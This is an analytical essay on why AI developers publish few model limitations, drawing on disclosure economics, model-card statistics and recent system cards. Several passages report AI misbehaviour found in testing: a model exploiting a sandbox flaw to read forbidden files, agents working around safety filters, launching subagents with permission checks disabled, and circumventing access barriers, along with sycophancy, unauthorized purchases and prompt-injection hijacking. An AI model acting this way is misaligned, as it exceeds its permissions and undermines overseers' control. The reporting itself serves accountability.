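# Why developers document so little about the limitations of their AI models: liability, competition and behaviour found after release

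## What counts as a documented limitation, and what under-supply means

Companies that release AI models usually publish a document with each one. The shorter kind, a model card, covers the model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Leading laboratories usually publish the longer kind, a system card, which also covers safety tests and the safeguards in the product around the model. Both are partly meant to tell readers where a model goes wrong, but many contain little about this. One explanation is that a plaintiff can use a written admission against the company that wrote it. Another is that rivals benefit from a developer's candour, and the race to release leaves no time for it. It may also be that many failures appear only once people are using the model. These explanations account for different kinds of omission, so some terms need defining first.

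### Where the documents come from and who reads them

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages to accompany every released model. Mitchell, Wu and their colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, presented the idea at a conference in January 2019. They borrowed it from electronics, where manufacturers ship components with datasheets showing performance under different test conditions. Buyers of machine learning had nothing comparable. Face recognition was the usual example. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial systems failed to detect her face, and it took outside researchers to show that the errors fell disproportionately on darker-skinned women.

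"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes a template with headings for intended uses, uses the developer advises against, test data, results for separate groups of people, and caveats. One of the paper's two sample cards covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. In the card's results, the program wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than any other group.

System cards came a little later. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, cites a 2022 proposal by Meta. Meta argued that products often combine several models, so a card for one model leaves out much of what the product does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model in two forms with different safeguards, so a description of the model without its safeguards would not fit either product.

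Developers mostly adopted these documents voluntarily. Fortune (2025) reported that Google committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclosing its models' limitations publicly, and Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, now lists more than fifty cards. Engineers, data scientists and compliance staff supply the contents. Customers read the cards to decide whether to buy, and downstream developers, who build products on someone else's model, read them to learn what to guard against. Regulators and researchers read them too. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind rival developers, who could compare results and plan their own systems, and people affected by a model, who might use a card to pursue remedies, a use that would concern a company's lawyers.

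The model card format cannot make developers report honestly. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writer's integrity, and they doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards.

### A usable statement and an empty one

A limitation is anything a model does badly, unreliably or harmfully that would matter to someone deciding whether or how to use it. A dangerous skill, such as finding security flaws, is not in itself a limitation, but being easily talked into attacking a hospital is. The term "failure mode" is narrower and means a specific way in which a model goes wrong, together with the conditions that cause it. For example, weakness in Thai is a limitation, while a failure mode would be giving medication doses in Thai that are wrong by a factor of ten when the question uses brand names.

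A firm that wants a model to place orders for its staff, for example, would find relevant test results in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The tests took place in simulated workplaces with email, web browsing and sales software, where the testers deliberately made instructions ambiguous and permissions complicated. The rate of unauthorized transactions was 6.8% for the model alone and 4.3% when it had OpenAI's confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user.

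The firm can keep the policy switched on, but these figures show that it leaves most of the problem in place, so a spending cap or a human sign-off may be worth paying for. The policy gives no protection against data leaks, which ran at 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it. The firm can't estimate its own leaks by multiplying 4.3% by its monthly orders, because OpenAI built these tasks to provoke mistakes.

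The "Known Limitations" section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) states that the model "may exhibit some of the general limitations of foundation models, such as hallucinations" (false statements presented as fact). This is true of every language model on the market, so it doesn't help a buyer choose between models or identify tasks to avoid. A rough test for an empty statement is whether it would still be true in a competitor's model card.

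The same card has a more useful disclosure under a different heading. On an automated test of safety across several languages, the model did 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor, though Google DeepMind adds that human reviewers found the losses to be overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. A company with customers in Warsaw or Bangkok would know from this to run its own checks, but not which languages got worse or how often the model fails in absolute terms. A disclosure can therefore be partly usable, and its heading is a poor guide to how usable it is. The "Known Limitations" section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* is a single sentence referring the reader to an older model's card.

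Error rates can also mislead when they are reported without the conditions under which they were measured. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed documentation formats and 22 empirical studies of their use. The longer edition of the review gives the example of a music recommender that scores well at matching listeners' existing tastes. That score has little relevance for a team that wants to introduce listeners to new genres. In *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI names the three sets of prompts behind its hallucination figures (fact-heavy questions, conversations that users had flagged as wrong, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions) and warns that the rates do not describe ordinary use. Conditions matter even when the rate is zero. GPT-6 Astra made no attempt to get round a particular safety monitor in testing, but OpenAI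 cautions that such a result does not establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Under-supply

Documentation is under-supplied, in the economic sense, when developers produce less information than would be worth producing given its value to everyone. Documentation that is short, or less than someone would have liked, is not necessarily under-supplied.

Let *c* be the cost of finding, checking and writing up a failure mode. Let *B* be the value of the write-up to everybody, less any harm it does, and let *b* be the part of *B* that the developer receives. Let *l* be the money the developer may lose through missed sales or lawsuits if it publishes. The write-up is worth producing if *B* > *c*, but a developer that considers only its own finances will produce it only if *b* > *c* + *l*. Documentation is under-supplied when *B* > *c* but *b* ≤ *c* + *l*.

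Suppose documenting a limitation costs a developer $100,000 and saves each of 2,000 customers $500 of testing, or $1 million in all. The information is worth ten times its cost. But if the developer gains only $60,000 in goodwill, it loses $40,000 by producing the information, not counting the cost of any lawsuit.

The developer captures so little of the benefit because published information is close to what economists call a public good. One person's use of it leaves no less for others, and once it is on a website the developer cannot charge for it or stop anyone from using it. Downstream developers can skip tests that each would otherwise have repeated. A rival learns which weakness to fix in its own model or mention to customers. People who have never bought anything from the developer may avoid an injury.

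Much of the term *l* is no loss to society. When a customer reads about a weakness and moves to a more suitable model, the sale goes to someone else. Compensation moves money from the company to the person it harmed, although the legal fees are a real cost. A developer can therefore have sound business reasons to withhold information that is well worth having.

This argument has limits, because developers do get some benefit from documentation. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of 32,000 model cards, reports that model cards have a moderate effect on how often people download a model. That effect is from having a card, however, and a frank account of failures could affect downloads differently from the rest of the document. Large customers can also ask for information privately, though a confidential answer to one client doesn't help anyone else. Winecoff and Bogen found that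 organizations typically give documentation low priority unless regulation requires it or clients specifically request it, which is roughly what one would expect if *b* is usually small but occasionally larger.

Documentation can also be too detailed. It takes time to read, and Winecoff and Bogen warn that excessive detail can overwhelm readers. A 300-page card that buries the model's one serious failure may serve a hospital worse than a single page would. Nobody can add up *B* for a real model, so the claim that limitations are under-supplied has to rest on indirect evidence, such as useful facts that developers had but left out, or cheap tests that nobody ran.

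The same mismatch exists inside companies. Winecoff and Bogen report that the staff who benefit most from documentation often don't write it, and that those who do believe it counts less toward promotion than product work. Under time pressure, some reuse text from another system's documentation. Published cards may be thin partly for these reasons, without anyone having decided to conceal anything.

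### Three gaps behind the same blank

A card that omits a failure looks the same to the reader whether the developer knew about the failure at release, could have known but didn't, or couldn't have known. NTIA complains that cards vary so much in content that it is hard to "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns".

A **withheld limitation** is one the developer knows about but does not publish. Outsiders rarely see direct evidence of withholding because that evidence is in internal records. Winecoff and Bogen note that these records can include details that never reach the public version.

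An **untested limitation** is one the developer could have found before release at reasonable cost but did not look for. Mitchell and colleagues' other sample card gives the example of an early version of Perspective API, a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Some users noticed that it performed poorly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". A developer can expose this fault with a simple test by writing template sentences, swapping identity terms in and out, and comparing the scores.

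A **limitation found in use** is one that was discovered only after release and that no reasonable test beforehand would have shown. Untested limitations usually surface in use eventually, so discovery by users isn't enough to put a limitation in this category. If a reasonable test would have caught the problem, the gap is one of testing, even when users found it first, as they did with the Perspective fault. Developers can be excused for not documenting a limitation at release only if no reasonable test would have revealed it.

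Much depends here on what counts as a "reasonable cost", and people will disagree about it. A test that seems too expensive compared with the developer's own gain *b* may seem reasonable compared with *B*. Almost any test also looks obvious in hindsight.

The distinction is harder to apply when it is unclear whether the developer knew about a limitation. Suppose a tester twice sees a shopping agent place an order without permission and mentions it in a chat channel, but nobody follows up. The developer then releases the model without mentioning the behaviour in the model card.

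It knew that the event had happened. It did not know the failure mode, because nobody had worked out what brought it on, and it barely knew the rate. If the tester had made 200 attempts, two failures suggest a rate of 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%, a thirtyfold range. If nobody counted the attempts there is no rate at all. The sensible answer seems to be to split the case. The observation is a withheld limitation, since "seen twice in testing, cause unknown" would have cost one line. The conditions and the rate are untested. Nothing about it belongs with limitations found in use, even if customers later report it as news. (Whether a company legally "knows" what one employee saw is a separate matter.)

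Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers had reported before launch that the model "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the company had no pre-launch test for it. The automated tests and a small trial with users went well, so OpenAI launched the update, then began withdrawing it within days.

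This is mostly an untested limitation. The testers' unease was too vague to count as knowledge of sycophancy, but OpenAI knew of the risk before the public raised it. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had research under way on related behaviour. After the withdrawal, it began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. The episode therefore fits less well among limitations found in use, although OpenAI stresses that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems.

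OpenAI also promised to explain known limitations when it announced smaller updates. In its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6, it disclosed a possible problem it had not resolved. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the model's messages stayed within policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced. Trials with real users had shown no such decline. OpenAI published both findings without reconciling them and promised to investigate. The disclosure took only a table row and a few sentences, which weakens the excuse that a developer must fully understand a failure before mentioning it.

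### Other kinds of secrecy

Developers also disclose little about how they build their models, but their motives differ from those for not documenting limitations, though critics often treat the two as the same. Training data may be proprietary or covered by a non-disclosure agreement, and rivals could copy methods that work well. NTIA records that Meta gave a percentage breakdown of data sources for its first LLaMA model but only a vague phrase for LLaMA 2, and that OpenAI described GPT-4 only as a Transformer-style model trained on public and licensed data and declined to give more detail about its architecture or dataset.

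A developer can publish a model's failures without disclosing their causes or how it built the model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the architecture, training data and methods of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed, but describes their system card as lengthy. The GPT-6 Astra card has one general sentence on the sources of its training data and many tables of failure rates. Someone who knew what was in the training data could, however, guess at some of a model's weaknesses.

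Security is a better reason for withholding information. Instructions that reliably defeat a model's safeguards immediately help attackers, and NTIA accepts that some sensitive information should go only to trusted groups, including government. But developers can publish how often attacks succeed, which helps customers plan, without revealing a working attack. OpenAI reports that in one outside test of GPT-6 Astra, hidden instructions in files and web pages hijacked the model in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios when attackers had 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor.

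## How much developers now say about what their models do badly

Most model cards have no section on the model's risks or limitations. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected all the available cards on Hugging Face, a website where companies and individuals publish models for others to download. In July 2024 the site held 765,973 models, of which 461,181 had a card. The researchers searched the cards automatically for sections on risks, limitations, bias, misuse and similar subjects, and found such a section in 64,116, or 14%.

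About 85% of those sections had no substance. In 52,983 cards, the developer had left the template text that asks for a description of risks. Most of the others without substance pointed to another model's card. That left 9,668 cards with substantive sections, roughly 2% of the total. Many developers had copied their text from someone else's card, and when Rao and colleagues kept only one card for each distinct text, 2,672 remained.

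Two years earlier, a larger share of cards contained information about risks. Liang and colleagues, in *What's documented in AI?*, found risk content in fewer than 17% of the 32,111 cards that Hugging Face held in October 2022. Rao and colleagues recounted the same cards and concluded that the share with a risk section had since fallen from 17% to 14%. That fall is uncertain, because they give the 2022 count as both 5,546 and 4,546, and the smaller number would make the 2022 share 14% as well. The fall in informative risk sections is much clearer. Only 367 of the 2022 sections lacked information, so between 13% and 16% of all cards had an informative one, compared with 2% in 2024. The number of cards with informative risk sections still roughly doubled over that period, while the total number of cards grew fourteenfold.

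These percentages describe the average upload, which may be quite different from the average download. The models behind the 2,672 distinct texts averaged about 118,500 downloads each, but that figure is inflated because Rao and colleagues kept the most popular card from each set of copies. Some copying is also reasonable. The researchers suspect that many newer models are adaptations of a well-known one and reuse its risk section. A lightly adapted model probably shares many of the original's faults, along with new ones that the copied text can't cover. A search by heading also misses failures reported elsewhere in a card, such as the multilingual regression in the Gemini 3.8 Flash card.

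When developers did describe limitations, the quality varied widely. Some gave warnings, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", that would be equally true of any competitor's model. Others named the condition that causes trouble, such as texts longer than 128 tokens (roughly a hundred English words), blemishes left in images by JPEG compression, or faulty labelling of the emotion fear.

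### Risks named and harms reported

Rao and colleagues also compared what developers warn about with harms that reached the news. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-edited collection of press reports, held 869 incidents in January 2025. The researchers used a language model, GPT-4o, to sort these incidents and the 37,401 risks mentioned in model cards, including copies, into the same seven categories.

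| Category | Share of risks named in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and lack of capability | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Misuse, including fraud | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | under 1% | 2% |

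Misuse and misinformation together account for 35% of incidents, the largest share according to Rao and colleagues, but discrimination and system failures are each more common than either alone. Among the larger categories, misuse has the widest gap in proportion to its size. It consists mostly of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, such as the deepfake videos that scammers used to take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The developer of one text-to-video model had warned only that it "outputs realistic faces".

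Much of this gap comes from misuse rather than from limitations that developers left out. A video model that produces a convincing face is working as intended, even if swindlers use it for fraud. Privacy is a better example of a missing limitation, because a model that leaks private information is failing the people who rely on it. Such leaks made up 7% of incidents, yet only 3% of developers' warnings concerned privacy and security combined.

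The comparison is loose. The database draws its incidents from press reports, which cover some kinds of harm more readily than others. Some incidents also involve machines quite unlike the language models that dominate Hugging Face, such as a warehouse robot that ruptured a can of bear spray. And because the researchers matched categories rather than individual models, their figures can't show whether any model later caused a harm that its card left out.

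### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual assessment of large developers, gave 13 companies a score out of 100 for how much they make public about their main model, from its training data to its effects after release. The average was 40, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI (now trading as SpaceXAI) and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

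Part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from changes in the index itself. For 2025 the team revised its indicators, the items it awards points for, and added new ones on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor them. It also scored some companies for the first time, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. In 2024 the companies submitted their own reports, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information itself for six of the 13. Companies that prepare their own reports score considerably higher.

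Comparing only the companies that the index scored in both years removes the effect of the newcomers, but not of the other changes. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. The smallest of these losses could easily come from the new indicators. Mistral was one of the six companies without a report of its own, which may explain some of its fall, but Meta's score halved even though it had its own report. A few reversals don't depend on the scoring. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

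A more serious problem is that much of the index covers things other than limitations. Thirty-four of the 2025 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power. One of these is whether a company discloses the main sources of user data in its training set. xAI scored zero on it, according to the *xAI Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the research centre that hosts the index. A company could therefore describe every known failure of its model and still get a poor overall score.

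The findings on risks are better than the average suggests. Wan and colleagues found that companies do tend to publish evaluations of their models' capabilities and risks, but often describe the tests in too little detail for an outsider to repeat them. Only some companies let outside evaluators test a model before release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on those questions will probably make fewer mistakes on them than on a customer's new ones, so a published error rate may be too low by an amount that nobody outside the company can estimate.

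The index also offers some indirect evidence about motives. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, ranked in the exact middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but lack incentives to be highly transparent. This is a conjecture from the pattern of scores, and the five could also have scored similarly because they watch and imitate one another. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three top scorers, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits the idea that a developer gains more from documentation when its customers ask for it.

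Wan and colleagues also point out that companies' scores differ too much for industry-wide pressures to be the main explanation. They put more weight on how highly each company prioritizes transparency. The two explanations are compatible if the pressures are weak enough for a determined company to ignore. IBM's score at least shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business.

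### System cards that report bad results

Some leading laboratories now say much more about their models' failures. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, has more than 200 pages, and its summary alone includes many unfavourable findings. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than another recent Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5, on an automated audit of misbehaviour, and it more readily accepted claims of authorization that it could not verify. It was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. It declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, so it gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. An outside tester saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment for tests, to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic reported this incident even though it rated the severity as low.

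Three other cards from around the same time show how much practice varies. SpaceXAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 dates from August, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra and Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.8 Flash both date from September. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Google, because Gemini 3.8 Flash is an incremental update to a line of cheaper models. Google DeepMind's index of cards also lists Gemini 4 Argon, from a newer series, and the Flash card does not show how the company documents its strongest models.

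OpenAI and Anthropic describe many failures and the circumstances in which they occur. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra tried to get round a barrier it met during a task, such as an access-denied error, in 19% of attempts, down from 64% for its predecessor. An office manager can use a description this specific to decide which folders the model shouldn't have access to.

The limitations section for Gemini 3.8 Flash is mostly generic. One item comes close to being useful: the model's knowledge extends to March 2026 in some subjects but only to January 2025 in others. The section doesn't identify the subjects, which a user would want to know. For further limitations it refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, which has the same sentence about hallucinations and a reference to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). That card refers to the one for 3.5 Flash, which refers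 to an older model's card, so a reader who follows all the references has to open five documents.

SpaceXAI says the primary purpose of the Grok 4.6 card is to detail the model's capabilities, to indicate where it is most useful. In the Grok 4.5 card, SpaceXAI had explained "capabilities" as "the strengths and limitations" of the model, words it left out of the later card. That edit is weak evidence of how much attention SpaceXAI gives to limitations, and the page counts are somewhat better evidence. Of the Grok 4.6 card's about 40 pages, 19 cover coding, office work, engineering and AI research, while one covers hallucination and five or six cover jailbreaks, refusals, mental health, honesty and sycophancy.

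Developers' published benchmark scores can also be unfavourable. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 came sixth out of eight on a test of very long programming jobs, scoring 31.9% against 50.0% for Claude Opus 5. It came first among five models on a benchmark of legal work, but scored only 15.8%, because graders require each piece of work to meet every criterion. A law firm would learn from this to check everything the model produces, but not which mistakes to expect.

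### Failure rates and missing tests

OpenAI gives rates for many of the failures it tests for. The summary of Anthropic's card gives a rate for only one kind of failure. During internal use of Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks and, very rarely, launching subordinate agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. At that rate, a customer running a million completions could see up to a hundred such cases. The figure includes only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic reports weak evidence that this model may be harder to monitor.

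Google DeepMind reports its safety results only as changes from the previous model. Unjustified refusals, for example, went up by 1.1 percentage points, but the model card gives no starting figure, so this could be a rise from 1% to 2.1% or from 20% to 21.1%. Readers can't work out the starting figure from earlier cards either, because Google DeepMind has changed its tests and warns that the new results are not directly comparable with the old ones.

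Developers sometimes publish wrong figures and correct them later. Five days after releasing the Grok 4.6 card, SpaceXAI corrected its results on four tests, including those for self-harm and honesty. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on a set of health benchmarks after almost three weeks because it had misconfigured the test.

It can be as useful for a developer to admit that it lacks a test as to report a result. OpenAI noticed during internal testing that its agents communicate with other agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, and it acknowledges that none of its published measurements cover this tendency. The developer of the shopping agent could likewise have disclosed the two unexplained orders and said that it had no test for that behaviour.

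Anthropic also reports testing how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign on its own. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive because the test appeared too easy to separate strong models and the targets were simulated people. Google DeepMind says it used test results for Gemini 3.7 Flash to assess severe risks from 3.8 Flash, because it found no meaningful new capabilities in the newer model. That may well be sensible, and the disclosure lets readers who disagree ask for tests of 3.8 Flash itself.

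Even a company that publishes many bad results can withhold a worse one. People can also disagree about what the published results mean. A review on the forum LessWrong, *GPT-6 Astra*, argues that several of OpenAI's claims about the model's alignment are unjustified, and that some of the behaviour OpenAI presents as an improvement may be a warning sign. But the reviewer could make that argument only because OpenAI had published the results.

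### Why page counts mislead

The longest model cards contain many unfavourable findings, but length is a poor measure of candour because these cards also include a lot of other material. In Anthropic's, about 40 pages report capabilities and another 27 concern the model's welfare, so roughly a third of the document is mainly about something other than how the model might fail a user.

A short model card can also understate how much a company has published. Google reports its tests for severe risks in separate documents, such as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research. Counting only the model card's pages would miss these documents, but counting every document in a chain of references would include the same generic sentence several times.

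Long cards are also harder to read. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, another LessWrong review, concentrates on what has changed since the previous models, even though its writer has worked through many of these cards. A customer reading one for the first time can't narrow their reading in this way.

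## Why customers cannot simply read silence as bad news

A hospital that finds nothing in a model card about medication doses in Thai could assume the worst. If every customer did that, a developer with decent results would lose sales by leaving them out, and only developers with terrible results would have a reason to keep quiet. Economists have known this argument, which they call unravelling, since about 1980. According to it, customers' suspicion is enough to make developers disclose bad news, even without a law. Many model cards contain very little bad news, so part of the argument probably fails for AI models.

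### How unravelling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxed apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside but know that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but can't lie, because anyone can count the apples afterwards. If the seller says that a box contains at least six, the buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

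The reasoning is similar with several sellers. Imagine four developers whose models have expected harms to a typical customer of 10, 40, 70 and 100 points, where 100 is the worst possible. If none of them publishes, customers expect the average, 55, from each. The developers at 10 and 40 gain by publishing. Customers then expect 85 from the two that are still silent, so the developer at 70 publishes too. The last developer gains nothing by publishing, but customers can now work out its result anyway.

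Grossman considered this outcome fairly obvious when sellers compete. His more surprising result was that it also holds for a monopolist selling a new product to one-time buyers, the seller with the most to gain from misleading them. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, also from 1981, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who can conceal any of his data about a product but cannot misreport it. Because the buyer suspects that anything withheld is unfavourable, the salesman does best to conceal nothing that matters.

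Unravelling, in which sellers disclose what they know because buyers treat silence as bad news, happens only if buyers know that the seller has the information. The seller must also be able to prove what it knows at no cost, and buyers must notice when something is missing and draw the right conclusion from it.

Both economists acknowledged that this condition is demanding. Grossman limited his result to facts that are easy to state and check, such as the weight of a diamond. A doctor can name the medical school they attended, but nobody can check a claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, and a patient might need four years of medical training to understand the grounds for it. Milgrom noted that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know".

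### Silence from developers that never tested

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings. One of his answers was that managers sometimes have no information and can't prove it, so a manager who withholds a bad forecast can pass for one who has none.

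Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, applied this idea to dangerous products. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do, but customers can't see whether it has paid. A firm that hasn't tested would like to say so and be believed. Polinsky and Shavell assume that no auditor could certify that a firm hasn't tested, because an outsider can't establish that it has no results.

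A worked example shows how much silence this allows. Suppose the harm from each developer's model is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and a share *q* of developers have tested their models and know their own figures. Publishing is free, nobody lies, customers reason correctly, and developers don't pay for the harm their models do. A developer that has tested will publish if its figure is below a cut-off, *t*, which is the harm customers expect from a silent developer. Because customers reason correctly, *t* equals the average harm among all silent developers.

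Some of the silent developers never tested, and their average is 50. The others tested and got a result above the cut-off, so their average lies halfway between *t* and 100. For *t* to be the average of everyone who is silent, the shortfall of the untested developers below it must balance the excess of the others above it:

(1 − *q*) × (*t* − 50) = *q* × (100 − *t*)/100 × (100 − *t*)/2

The left side is the share of developers that haven't tested, multiplied by how far their average falls below the cut-off. The right side is the share that tested and stayed silent, multiplied by how far their average exceeds it. Multiplying out leaves *q* × *t*² − 200*t* + 10,000 = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 100 is

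*t* = 100 × (1 − √(1 − *q*)) / *q*

If three quarters of developers have tested, the cut-off is 66.7. Out of 100 developers, 75 have tested, and 50 of those publish. The other 25 stay silent, and their models' average harm is 83.3. The 25 developers that never tested are also silent, and their average is 50. The average for all 50 silent developers is therefore 66.7, equal to the cut-off, as the formula requires.

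Customers judge the harm from silent developers' models correctly on average but misjudge nearly every individual developer. They overestimate the expected harm from an untested model by about 17 points and underestimate the average harm from a withheld result by the same amount. Some customers will therefore avoid a model that would have suited them, and others will buy one they would have rejected.

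| Developers that have tested | Cut-off | Share of tested developers that stay silent | Share of all developers that stay silent | Share of silent developers withholding a result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 53.6 | 46% | 87% | 13% |
| 50% | 58.6 | 41% | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 66.7 | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 76.0 | 24% | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 90.9 | 9% | 10% | 90% |

Silence disappears only slowly as *q*, the share of developers who have tested their models, approaches 1. Even when 99% have tested, a tenth of all developers stay silent, and nine in ten of those are withholding a bad result. When only a quarter have tested, customers expect 53.6 from a silent developer, barely worse than the 50 they would expect from a model they knew nothing about. Withholding a bad result then barely harms a developer's reputation.

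The example takes *q* as given, although developers actually decide whether to test. It also assumes that customers never find out who has tested. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye showed that a firm withholds less as investors become more likely to find out whether it has information. By the same logic, a list of the tests a developer ran, even without results, would make withholding harder, unless the developer could leave a test off the list without anyone noticing.

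### When publishing has a price

A company may also stay silent when everyone knows it has the information. In a 1983 model by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, a company always has the information but pays a fixed cost if it publishes. In the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, Zhu explains this cost as the damage that competitors, shareholders or employees could do with the information. Outsiders can't tell whether a silent company has bad news or better news that isn't worth the cost of publishing.

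If every developer has tested and publishing costs as much in lost business as 10 extra points of harm, the cut-off on the scale used above is 80, and the fifth of developers above it stay silent. Customers expect a harm of 90 from them, the average between 80 and 100. A developer at 85 is better than customers assume, but publishing would leave it as badly off as if it were at 95, so it stays silent. Customers can still read silence as bad news here, but they can't tell how bad. Each further point of cost lowers the cut-off by two points, and at a cost of 50 nobody publishes.

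More developers stay silent when both problems are present. If publishing carries a 10-point penalty and a quarter of developers haven't tested, the cut-off falls to about 56, and 44% of the developers that have tested stay silent, compared with a third when publishing carries no penalty.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) treats both problems as versions of one problem, in which each company has a cost of disclosure that outsiders can't see. In Verrecchia's model the cost is the same for every company. In Dye's it is zero for companies that have information and infinite for those that don't. An AI developer's cost probably lies in between and depends on things such as the risk of a lawsuit or how easily a rival could use the information. Customers who see a blank in a model card therefore have to guess both the missing result and the developer's cost of disclosing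 it.

In the same paper, Bertomeu and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that costs always lead to silence. Full disclosure is possible if no company's cost exceeds the company's value, although they argue that companies would more plausibly settle on an outcome with some silence where one exists. They also found that many of the earnings forecasts managers chose to publish were worse than expected. In their model, a company with a low cost will publish a result that others would withhold.

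This may be part of the reason Anthropic and OpenAI publish so many unfavourable findings, though a cost estimated from earnings forecasts is weak evidence of the cost to an AI developer. Dye's model also allows for some unfavourable disclosure. If three quarters of developers have run tests, they publish any result up to 66.7, including the worse-than-average results between 50 and 66.7.

### Which assumptions fail for AI models

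*Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence on how developers decide what to write. It draws on interviews with 17 developers who had documented generative AI models on Hugging Face or on GitHub, another site where people share software. Nine of them also let the researchers analyse their documents. The developers' accounts give reasons to doubt each of the assumptions behind unravelling.

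When documentation leaves out a limitation, customers often can't assume that the developer knows about it. One developer, whose model handles images and text, had run a bias test because it was easy to add and other companies used it, but had not tested for hallucinations because few companies seemed to. A second, at a start-up that makes efficient language models, believed that benchmarks for hallucination and bias existed but said the company was putting efficiency first. A third saw no need to report bias because the training data was public and other people were perhaps already checking it. These limitations were untested, so a customer who assumed the developers were hiding known failures would have been wrong.

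Among small developers who adapt other people's models, *q* is therefore probably low for many kinds of failure. At the leading laboratories it must vary widely between failures. Everybody knows that they test for hallucinations, so a system card that omitted the hallucination rate would look suspicious. Hardly anyone outside knows whether they have tested how their models answer questions in Thai about doses of medicines identified by brand name. Unravelling should work best for standard tests and worst for the specific failures that a particular customer needs to know about. The longest system cards roughly fit this prediction, but that could also be because standard tests are cheaper to run and report.

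Even developers that have tested their models have trouble proving how well they perform. An interviewee who worked on large general-purpose models complained that "everyone tests their model on different tasks". This developer said that some competitors report their scores on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, only under the looser of its two marking schemes. A developer whose model fails on 3% of difficult prompts can't easily show that it is better than a rival's that fails on 1% of easy ones, and customers may take the more honest figure as a sign of a worse model. A developer of a storytelling model had found no suitable benchmark.

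Grossman proposed that sellers offer warranties for qualities they can't prove. A carmaker can't demonstrate how well it builds its cars, but it can promise to pay if they break down, and buyers will suspect a carmaker that refuses. Some developers on open platforms disclaim liability instead. One interviewee's team pasted the same disclaimer into every model card, and another interviewee wanted a licence under which the owner takes no responsibility for anything users do. Where disclaimers like these are routine, customers learn little from a developer's refusal to guarantee its model.

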